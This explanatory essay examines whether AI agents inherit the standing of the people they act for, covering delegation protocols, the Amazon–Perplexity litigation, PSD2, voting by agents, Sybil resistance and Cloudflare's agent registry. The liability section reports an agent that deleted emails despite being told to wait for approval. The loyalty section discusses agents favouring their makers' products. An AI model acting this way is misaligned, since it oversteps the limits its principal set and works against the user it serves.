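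A second ranking lets individual researchers keep using their position to win work, and the software projects still receive every report. But the researchers still compete with companies for bounties, which usually go to whoever reports a flaw first. The rankings also separate individuals from companies, so one person with a strong AI system still counts as an individual. Separating people from AI would be even harder if almost every report involves both, as at curl. The same maintainers also have to deal with every report, whichever ranking it counts towards.

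## Whether an agent inherits the standing of the person it acts for

A rule that keeps AI agents out also limits what people can do through them. Suppose Ann may shop at an online store, enter a lottery for campsites and vote in a referendum. It isn't obvious that her agent may do all three for her.

A person's standing has four parts: access (permission to use the mechanism), quota (how much of it they may use), voice (the right to have their vote or comment counted), and liability (the duty to answer for the consequences). People already treat these separately when they send another human in their place. A friend can usually collect Ann's parcel, but many elections don't let the friend vote for her, and Ann doesn't normally have to pay if the friend breaks a window on the way.

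### How an agent shows whom it acts for

The signed requests that some agents send to websites name the company running the agent, but not the person using it. South and colleagues describe how to add that person in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that she has given it the permissions it needs. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let a person give, say, a scheduling app access to her calendar. If Ann wants a train ticket, it works roughly like this:

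1. Ann logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent has its own credential, which describes the software and who runs it.
3. Ann approves a delegation that links the two credentials and sets limits. The agent may buy one ticket, spend at most $80, and act only until Friday.
4. The agent shows the delegation to the railway's website, which checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and whether Ann has cancelled.
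5. The website sells the ticket if the purchase is within the limits and refuses it otherwise.

If the agent asks a second agent to compare fares, cryptography can ensure that the second gets no more authority than the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an AI model may have chosen the limits. If Ann says "sort out my trip" and the model turns this into permission to spend $800, the cryptography will enforce the wrong limit.

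Cancelling a delegation is harder when several people share an agent. The survey describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. If Ann and her brother both authorise an agent to manage their mother's medical appointments, Ann can withdraw and the agent will keep working for her brother. That is sensible for appointments, but if the agent were voting for each of them, Ann's withdrawal should remove her vote even though the agent is still running.

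Payment companies are building similar tools. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction through signed mandates tied to its contents. An agent can't use Ann's approval of a $75 ticket to buy a $500 one.

AgentKit, a product from the project behind World ID, attaches a proof of personhood to an agent, so a website that gives each person one pseudonym can tell when two agents belong to the same person. This is useful for enforcing quotas but less useful for liability, because the website doesn't know whom to sue and the proof doesn't show what the person has authorised.

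### A user's permission against a site's refusal

The main American case on access concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity launched anyway and left out the line of text that would have let Amazon detect when a user had switched the agent on and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

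In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought the agent's access might be illegal without Amazon's permission, even though the user had allowed it (Cooley law firm, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's. In the court's view, the user visited the store and the agent was her tool.

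The court decided the case on access, so it left open whether a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts, because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court assumed in that case that the company itself had accessed Facebook. An agent that connects to a store from its maker's servers may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one on the user's laptop, even if both do the same shopping for the same person.

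Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September, a day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

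At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). That would fit the appeals court's reasoning, since the claim concerns the company's actions rather than its users'. By 1 December the judge had cut part of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The trial date is 27 September 2027, though the judge set it before the appeal ruling (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

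At the end of 2026, American users have no established right to bring an agent to a site that refuses it. The site can forbid agents in its terms and block those it detects, but it may struggle to use anti-hacking law against the maker of a tool that runs on the user's own computer.

### Choosing one's own tools

Perplexity says it is fighting for "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). People already use password managers and price-comparison tools without asking each shop. The argument is stronger for some disabled people. Someone who can't use a mouse or make sense of a crowded page may need an agent to shop without another person's help. A site could ban agents and exempt disabled users. But then someone would have to decide who qualifies, and customers would have to disclose their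 medical history to shop there.

A platform that bans outside agents can also favour its own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Yet Amazon turns other companies' agents away from its own shop. This rule separates Amazon from its competitors more than it separates humans from agents. A mechanism that claimed to be credibly neutral could not adopt it. Amazon has never promised to be neutral, but a payment system or a public grant programme might make that promise.

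Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. An operator with these worries could require identification and a secure login, which is milder than a ban.

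The general argument against inheritance is that mechanisms rely on human time being scarce. Chen and colleagues write that designers built markets for people "whose attention is scarce, whose strategizing is costly". Perplexity accused Amazon of objecting to agents because they don't see its advertising. A free news site that depends on advertising has a better complaint than a shop that also earns money from the sale. However, scarce time is mostly a reason to limit how much an agent does. An agent that buys one washing machine for Ann uses about as much of the store's capacity as Ann would, but one that checks every price each minute uses far more.

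### The EU rule for payments

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives people a conditional right to use an intermediary, a company that starts a payment from a customer's bank account at her request. Under Article 66, the bank must treat an order sent through such a company like one directly from the customer, particularly in its timing, priority and charges, unless it has objective reasons for a difference. The bank can't require the company to sign a contract with it first. The company needs a licence and the customer's explicit consent, and it must identify itself to the bank for every payment.

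PSD2 also bars the intermediary from changing the amount or the recipient, or using the customer's data for other purposes. A bank can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised use, but it has to report the refusal to its regulator.

The identification rule and the ban on discrimination support each other. Amazon would have used the identifying text to block Perplexity's agent, so Perplexity had a reason to leave it out. If a site must treat labelled and unlabelled agents alike, hiding an agent doesn't get its owner better treatment, even if the site can't detect agents at all.

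PSD2's planned successor, the Payment Services Regulation, keeps the principle. The European Commission's 2023 proposal lists obstacles that banks may not impose on intermediaries, such as extra checks that direct customers don't face. It also requires banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see which companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access. The dashboard lets ordinary people carry out the revocation step of authenticated delegation.

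None of this by itself gives an AI agent a right of access. An agent that logs in with Ann's password isn't a licensed intermediary, so its maker would need a licence or a partner that has one. The rule also suits banks better than most websites. Unlike an open forum, a bank knows its customers, handles payments of exact amounts, and works under a regulator that already supervises both sides.

### Liability and loyalty

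The Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one who visits the store, so she may also be the one who breaks its rules. Smith worried that, under Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law, users could have faced criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. The opinion leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example if its agent causes damage.

Holding a principal fully liable for her agent's actions seems fair when the agent does what she asked, but less fair when it ignores her. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted them anyway. If a similar failure harmed a stranger, holding the principal liable would punish someone who had taken reasonable care, though the stranger would be no more to blame.

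A delegation with explicit limits helps to divide the loss. If Ann's agent buys a $500 ticket under an $80 limit, the railway could have checked the limit and should refund her. If it buys a $75 ticket for the wrong day, the railway had no way to know the day was wrong, so Ann should pay and then, if the software was faulty, claim from the company that sold it. PSD2 makes it easier for a customer to get back an unauthorised payment. When she reports it, her bank normally has to refund her and then recover the money from the intermediary if the intermediary was responsible.

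Agents can also fail their principals by serving the company that made them. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of "Alexa for Shopping", which Amazon introduced in May 2026. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising influences its recommendations. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure wouldn't be enough, because customers can't see the options an agent passed over. They would give developers and deployers a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to act in the user's best interests within the task the user delegates.

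Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026 and still a discussion draft in August, takes a similar approach. It would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and prohibit agents from benefiting themselves at their users' expense. Such a duty would strengthen the case for treating an agent's action as its principal's own. But it would be hard to enforce against an agent that chooses a slightly worse washing machine, since the customer may never find out.

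### Votes and comments

Voice is the hardest part of standing to delegate, because its value depends on the message being what the person actually thinks. Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, shows how badly an honest agent can misrepresent a person's preferences. The trades scored 0.55, against an attainable 0.89, and poorly represented preferences accounted for about 0.29 of the gap. Agents that understood their principals perfectly but traded no better might therefore have scored about 0.84.

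Books are also an easier test than politics, because a reader usually knows which of two books she wants. A voter may change her mind after hearing the arguments, and an agent working from her past opinions can't predict that change.

Mistakes matter less in a large vote if they are random. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour a proposal and everyone votes through an agent. If 20 per cent of the agents on each side vote the wrong way, the proposal gets

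0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,

and still passes. If the mistakes all go one way, so that 20 per cent of the supporters' agents vote against and every opponent's agent votes correctly, it gets only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and fails. A single company whose agents lean slightly towards one side could therefore change the result without forging a vote. Each voter would have a valid delegation, and most would have no complaint.

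Buterin proposed personal voting agents in February 2026, according to BeTrueCore's reply, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore is a project designing its own voting system. Buterin's agents would learn from a user's past actions and vote for her in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that make decisions by voting on a blockchain. The aim is to raise turnout and make DAOs less dependent on large token holders.

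DAOs often count tokens instead of people, so an owner with fifty tokens has fifty votes whether she runs one agent or ten. Agents could still make a large difference by raising turnout. If the owners of only 20 per cent of the tokens vote, somebody with 11 per cent has a majority alone. If turnout rose to 80 per cent, the same person would have less than 14 per cent of the votes cast.

BeTrueCore agrees that turnout is low but argues that people should vote for themselves. Its design encrypts each vote and hides all results until 8 p.m., so voters can't follow the majority, and AI systems may read but not vote. The objection to voting by agents is reasonable to some extent, since an agent can only estimate what its principal wants. But the design seems unlikely to raise turnout, because each participant would make seven decisions a day, which BeTrueCore says take no more than one or two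 hours. It would also weight votes by the quality of each person's past "ethical judgments", so some authority or formula would have to decide which judgments were good. And encryption can't show whether a voter made up their own mind or copied their agent's suggestion.

A narrower delegation would avoid some of these problems. Ann could let her agent vote on routine spending for three months, but require it to ask her about anything that changes the rules. She would then have to make only a few decisions herself instead of hundreds, and the time limit would restrict how long the agent could keep voting on a mistaken understanding of her views.

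A public comment can be useful even if nobody holds the opinion in it. An official who wants to know whether a new bridge will flood can learn from an accurate comment by anyone's agent. But if she wants to know how many residents oppose the bridge, an agent should submit a comment only for a resident who has seen it and agrees with it.

### One quota for all of a person's agents

A natural compromise is to let agents inherit access but make all of one person's agents share her quota. Suppose a park allocates 100 campsites by lottery among 1,000 people. 200 of them use agents to submit 20 entries each, and the other 800 enter once by hand. The agents' owners then hold 4,000 of the 4,800 entries and win about 83 sites. If all of a person's agents share one entry, everyone has a 10 per cent chance and the agents' owners win about 20 sites, in proportion to their share of the applicants.

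Software still has to enforce this when agents act at the same time. Two of Ann's agents may both check that she hasn't entered, and then both enter. *Provable Authority* describes preventing this kind of problem with delegated spending limits by reserving part of the allowance before each action and only then issuing a single-use credential. The first of Ann's agents would reserve her entry, and the second would find none left.

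The compromise works for campsites because the quota is already what each person should get. It works badly where the operator set a generous quota expecting few people to use it all. Suppose a town of 10,000 lets each resident send ten comments a year on planning matters, and residents send 0.2 on average, or 2,000 in total. Then 30 per cent of residents get agents that use the whole allowance, while the rest behave as before. If a comment takes five minutes to read, the town's workload changes as follows.

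| Agents in use | Comments allowed per resident | Total comments | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2,000 | 167 hours |
| 30% of residents | 10 | 31,400 | 2,617 hours |
| 30% of residents | 3 | 10,400 | 867 hours |
| 30% of residents | 1 | 4,400 | 367 hours |

(The last two rows assume that no resident without an agent sends more than the lower limit.) Nobody in this example breaks the shared quota. The town can cut the allowance to one comment a year, but then a resident with good objections to three different buildings could comment on only one. It could instead keep the allowance of ten and stop reading every comment in full.

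Like other caps, a shared quota doesn't reduce differences in agent quality, so richer principals with better agents can still get more from their quota.

Some agents work for many principals. An accountant's agent may file tax returns for 500 clients, and each filing should count against that client's quota rather than the agent's. The website can identify the client from the delegation. This rule is more troubling in a vote. If 500 members of a DAO that gives each person one vote all authorise the same campaigner's agent, the agent casts 500 valid votes, much as the puppeteers at Idena controlled accounts that belonged to real people.

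British elections limit this problem for human proxies by letting one person vote for no more than four others. The limit works because a proxy is a single person. An AI company could run a separate copy of its agent for each of a million voters, and every copy would comply with the limit. An effective limit would have to apply to whoever controls the copies' instructions. That might be the company, a campaign that paid for the subscriptions, or each voter separately, and the delegations could look the same in all three cases.

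## Whether levelling can do without trusted gatekeepers

If a million voters use separate copies of one company's agent, the votes alone don't show who controls them, and anyone who wants to know has to take somebody's word for it. The same difficulty leads to a general argument against class-based rules:

1. A class-based rule needs to know each participant's class.
2. Participants' messages don't reveal it.
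3. Somebody outside the mechanism therefore has to certify it.
4. Participants then have to trust the certifier, which brings back the gatekeeper that credible neutrality tries to do without.

### How far the argument holds

The first step is true by definition for class-based rules but doesn't apply to uniform ones. Outsiders can check a batch auction's published rules for hidden favours, but they can't tell by reading a certificate whether its holder is human.

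The second step depends on how well agents can imitate people. If a website's test uses only messages and every person passes it, an agent that can send any message a person can send will pass too. A test that only software can pass, such as writing a thousand lines of code in a second, doesn't help, because an agent posing as a person can deliberately fail it. Messages can prove that a participant is using software, but not that it isn't. Detection still catches poor imitations, but owners of agents that imitate people well have little reason to label them voluntarily if they expect worse treatment.

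A mechanism can avoid the third step by charging participants instead of certifying them, but the rule then sorts them by what they can afford. The fourth step is correct but doesn't specify how much trust is needed. An issuer with rivals, public records and a one-year mandate requires much less trust than a sole issuer without public records or a one-year mandate.

### Douceur's theorem

In 2002 Douceur proved a related result about counting participants. His model is a network of computers that know each other only through messages. Every message reaches every computer within a fixed time, and the computers can use ordinary cryptography but can't break it. Honest computers follow the rules, while faulty ones do whatever their resources allow. Without a trusted authority, an honest computer has to decide which identities to accept.

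In this setting, two computers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. For example, the honest computer can pick a random number *y* and ask each identity to find *x* and *z* such that

hash(*x*, *y*, *z*) ends in *n* zeros (in binary).

Solvers can only keep guessing. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

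Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant can present *ρ* identities. If an old phone has to be able to solve the puzzle in a minute, a server 1,000 times as fast can pose as 1,000 participants.
- **Testing at different times.** If the network tests newcomers as they arrive, even the old phone can register a new identity every minute, or 1,440 a day.
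- **Vouching.** Suppose a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it. An attacker with the resources of six weak computers can get five identities accepted directly, and these can vouch for as many fake ones as it likes.
- **Uncoordinated vouching.** If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, one weak attacker can convince 200 separate groups of five and end up with 200 identities.

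Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority unless three conditions hold. Everyone must have nearly identical resources. The whole system must test all identities at the same moment. And if members can vouch for newcomers, the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty members in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. In a network of a million members of whom 1 per cent are faulty, for example, a newcomer would need more than 10,000 vouchers.

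The authority can be hard to notice. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers partly by their IP addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy change to internet addressing, unrelated to the storage network, would have undermined this protection.

An authority isn't enough either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that an authority issues one identity per participant. In practice, somebody has to check this manually or in person, and cancel lost and stolen identities.

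The theorem concerns only the number of participants. A network that met all three conditions could verify that it had 1,000 distinct participants without identifying which were AI agents, and a rule of one vote per human requires both facts.

Idena came unusually close to meeting the conditions about resources and timing. Its simultaneous puzzles tested human attention, which is spread much more evenly among people than computing power, but puppeteers still rented real accounts. The tests would be less useful today if AI agents can solve the picture puzzles, because anyone could buy the resource that used to be roughly equal.

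### Payment, stakes and computing power

A fee is the simplest way to avoid certifying anyone. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let AI agents pay for access without having to identify themselves. This extends paid access from web crawlers to any caller and any resource (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare's account of its plans, Galilee, Papper and Galloni give the example of a nonprofit that supplies data. It could block any person or bot that exceeds a rate limit, let them pay to continue, and spend the money on handling the extra load.

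This is a fair solution for the nonprofit because its servers are scarce and money can buy more of them. In an election, the same rule would amount to selling votes. A refundable stake would also favour rich voters.

Computing puzzles may be worse for levelling than direct charges, even though they look more equal because nobody pays directly. A puzzle that takes a minute on an old phone takes 0.06 seconds on a server that is 1,000 times as fast. People with strong agents are likely to have access to more computing power than people without them, so the puzzle favours the participants whose advantage the rule is meant to reduce.

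Douceur also considers testing storage. Each identity must store a large block of unique data and repeatedly return random pieces of it on request, which catches an attacker who reuses the same disk for several identities. However, the data has to fill most of a participant's storage throughout the test, which leaves honest participants little room for anything else.

### Vouching and approved devices

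Vouching replaces a central authority with the existing members, but no single threshold both admits honest newcomers and keeps attackers out. Requiring five vouchers excludes a newcomer who knows only three members but still admits Douceur's attacker with six computers. Lowering the threshold to three admits her but makes the attack easier. The network could investigate suspicious groups of members, but then somebody has to decide which groups are suspicious.

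Device attestation uses keys built into a phone or computer to prove what hardware and software it is running. Mozilla's *PACT* describes two versions, including Web Environment Integrity, which Google proposed and abandoned in 2023. Under that design, an attester would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and each website would have decided which browsers to admit. If websites had adopted lists of approved browsers, launching a new browser would have become almost impossible.

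The other version, Apple's device-based tokens, protects privacy better, but only if the party that vouches for the device doesn't collude with the party that issues the token, since together they could track users. Mozilla says Apple therefore can't open the system to other ways of vouching for people without weakening its privacy. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* objects mainly that attestation gives a few hardware and operating-system vendors control of people's devices.

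Confirming that a device is approved also does little to establish who or what is using it. At $100 a phone, someone could pose as 50 participants for $5,000, and each phone could run an agent. The manufacturer could forbid agent software, but that would give it even more power over what people do with their phones.

### Several issuers

A website can accept certificates from several issuers so that it doesn't depend on just one. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing any given honest person, and that these failures are independent. The website accepts each certificate only once.

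| Certificates required | Chance that an attacker can mass-produce accounts | Chance that an honest person is shut out | Accounts an honest person can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single approved issuer | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1 |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1 |

Requiring two of the three issuers works better on both counts than relying on a single issuer. But participants still have to trust that two issuers won't collude, and somebody has to choose the three. The issuers' failures may not be independent either. If all three check the same government's passports, a dishonest passport office can defeat them all.

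Hadfield and colleagues propose another way to divide trust. A neutral third party could hold sensitive records about an agent and its principal, and disclose them only through due legal process if the agent caused harm. The third party then couldn't lawfully expose people on its own initiative, though it could still leak the records.

The most ambitious plan for having many issuers is Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. In Mozilla's design, a site that already knows a user, perhaps through a paid subscription, gives her browser anonymous tokens. Another site can accept one of these tokens and give her a credential with a hidden counter, which the site raises when she behaves well and lowers when she doesn't. Her agent can use the same credential, so she bears the consequences of what it does.

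The second site learns only that the token came from one of the issuers it trusts. This protects the user's privacy but makes a careless issuer hard to identify. The site has to give everyone the same initial access, in practice the level that suits its weakest issuer. Mozilla warns that sites without enough information may accept only well-known issuers, which could create a new kind of gatekeeper. It proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse came through each issuer without revealing which users were involved.

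The blogger at ai.rud.is (2026), who has worked on internet-wide measurement, thinks the cryptography is sound but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. He also predicts a ratchet effect, in which optional tokens gradually become compulsory without anyone deciding they should. To see how this could happen, suppose a site gets 900 honest visits and 100 abusive ones, so 10 per cent of visits are abusive. If 80 per cent of the honest visits come with tokens and none of the abusive ones do, abuse makes up 36 per cent of the visits without tokens. If 95 per cent of the honest visits have tokens, that share rises to 69 per cent. The site then has a good reason to block all visits without tokens, including the 45 from honest visitors whose behaviour has not changed.

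Mozilla answers that people without tokens could still use existing methods such as CAPTCHAs, so they would be no worse off than today. But Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which gives sites little reason to keep offering them. Archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers would probably be among the first to lose access. The ai.rud.is post therefore calls for independent issuers with an accreditation process, appeals for anyone refused a token, and a promise never to penalise visitors who don't have a token.

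### The dispute over Cloudflare

Cloudflare already decides which web agents many sites recognise. In *The age of agents*, Lee describes the company's category of "signed agents". To qualify, an agent must generally act for end users, its platform must sign its requests so that Cloudflare can validate them, and it must follow Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lee says the category lets site owners admit useful agents while still blocking harmful bots. Anyone can view the directory of signed agents.

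The developer Jordi Montes objected to one company running an allowlist for the open web. "We need protocols, not gatekeepers," he wrote, as quoted in The Torment Nexus' *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* He agrees that agents need some form of identity but wants proof of delegation that doesn't depend on any one company. Montes sells a service that lets agents make and accept payments, so he benefits when websites admit them.

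The Torment Nexus adds that Cloudflare withdrew its services from KiwiFarms, a notorious website, leaving it exposed to attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called his decision "dangerous". Many people may agree with dropping KiwiFarms and still not want one executive to have that power.

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) considers signed requests the right technology but complains that getting onto Cloudflare's list also requires a minimum volume of traffic, and that the company removes agents whose traffic goes quiet. Newcomers may struggle to get traffic until they are on the list.

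Cloudflare's best answer is an open format. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes that a registry of agents be a plain list of web addresses where websites can find the agents' public keys. Anyone can publish a list, and a website can use several at once. A university could maintain one for research agents, for example, without asking Cloudflare. Galilee and colleagues likewise describe the company as "one option, not the whole stack".

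The open format makes it much easier to compete with Cloudflare's list, but Cloudflare still publishes its own and chooses its customers' default settings. According to Cloudflare's *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules"), domains that join from 15 September 2026 will by default block agents and AI training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare reasons that advertisements show an owner wants human visitors. That is plausible, but one company's judgement will apply to every new customer who doesn't change the setting.

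Cloudflare also supplies much of the evidence about the problem it sells tools to solve. For example, *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) repeats the company's claim that most traffic is now automated. According to an objection reported by ai.rud.is, an earlier figure of about 58 per cent covered only requests for HTML pages, while Cloudflare's own data for all traffic showed that about two-thirds was human.

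Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out the company's latest proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* illustrates the problem with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" would let a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

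This would be fairer than banning everyone who uses the same agent. But if the agent's provider assigns the identifiers, sites have to trust the provider not to give one customer several. Cloudflare developed the proposal with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, and Rijo notes that the coalition taking it to the IETF has not named its members. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare's directory has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, so somebody has to judge about 2,600 a year.

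### Temporary gatekeepers

Buterin accepts centralised checks that each participant is a unique human until decentralised ones are available. He suggests three fail-safes for imperfectly neutral mechanisms, mostly with examples from blockchains. The first is to limit a mechanism's scope, for example by paying developers from transaction fees instead of newly created coins, which restricts how much they can receive. The second is to make rewards fade unless people explicitly renew them. The third is to run the mechanism on a separate layer that its users can abandon together if it goes wrong.

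A grant programme could apply all three to a personhood check by using it only to limit applications, ending it after one year unless participants vote to keep it, and accepting another form of proof from anyone who distrusts the issuer. An expiry date is especially useful because it requires the gatekeeper to win approval to continue, rather than requiring its opponents to organise to remove it.

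Freedom to leave protects site owners more than the people who send agents to their sites. An owner who dislikes Cloudflare's list can switch to another company, but a person whose agent is not on the list can't make that choice for the site, and she may have nowhere else to go if most sites use the same list.

Recent experience gives little reason to expect interim gatekeepers to give up their role. Google dropped Web Environment Integrity after strong public criticism, but the system had never become the web's standard check. Apple's tokens still depend on Apple's devices after four years. Cloudflare has accepted privacy-preserving tokens since 2019, and its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that new issuers still struggle to emerge because sites cannot report how reliable each issuer's tokens are. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group has lasted about two decades, although nobody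 presented it as temporary.

Comcast did end its system for slowing heavy users, because network improvements had made it unnecessary. Better technology could similarly make an identity check unnecessary, but so far AI progress has made people and agents harder to tell apart. These are only a few cases, and none of them had a binding expiry date, so they don't show whether Buterin's fail-safes would work.

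Cloudflare says that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. If attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, the company says, "we should stop". This is a better promise than a general commitment to openness because outsiders could check whether that condition has been met. But nobody outside the companies involved can enforce it.

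### Who holds power under each rule

The table shows who would typically hold power under each kind of rule. Actual mechanisms can divide it differently.

| Rule | Who certifies | Who sets the threshold | Who hears appeals | Who can change it | What a corrupt party could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auction or strategy-proof rule | Nobody, unless the rule counts participants | Designer | Operator or regulator | Operator, sometimes with a regulator's approval | Read sealed bids early and act on them |
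| Fee, stake or computing puzzle | Nobody | Operator | Usually nobody | Operator | Set a price that keeps rivals out |
| Cap per account | Nobody | Operator | Operator | Operator | Set the cap to suit a friend, or ignore a friend's extra accounts |
| Cap per person | Credential issuer | Operator | Issuer for credentials, operator for the cap | Operator | Give friends extra credentials |
| Vouching | Existing members | Founders or members | Members | Members | Admit fake members, who then admit more |
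| Device attestation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and website | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Shut out rival software |
| Two of three issuers | Any two issuers | Website | Each issuer | Website | Mass-produce accounts, if two issuers collude |
| Agent registry | Registry's keeper | Registry's keeper | Registry's keeper | Registry's keeper, though websites can switch | Leave a competitor off the list |
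| Detection of unlabelled agents | Detector's operator | Detector's operator | Website, if anyone | Detector's operator | Flag opponents as agents |
| Handicap | Whoever measures capability | Operator | Operator or regulator | Operator | Classify a strong friend as weak |
| Ban on agents | Moderators | Operator | Moderators | Operator | Enforce the ban only against outsiders |
| Approval of each bot | Reviewers | Reviewers, under a public policy | Community | Community | Approve friends' bots and delay others |
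| Separate pools | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Let a favoured agent into the human pool |
| Agent sharing its principal's quota | Identity provider | Principal for permissions, operator for the quota | Identity provider and operator | Operator | Invent principals, or link people's activity |
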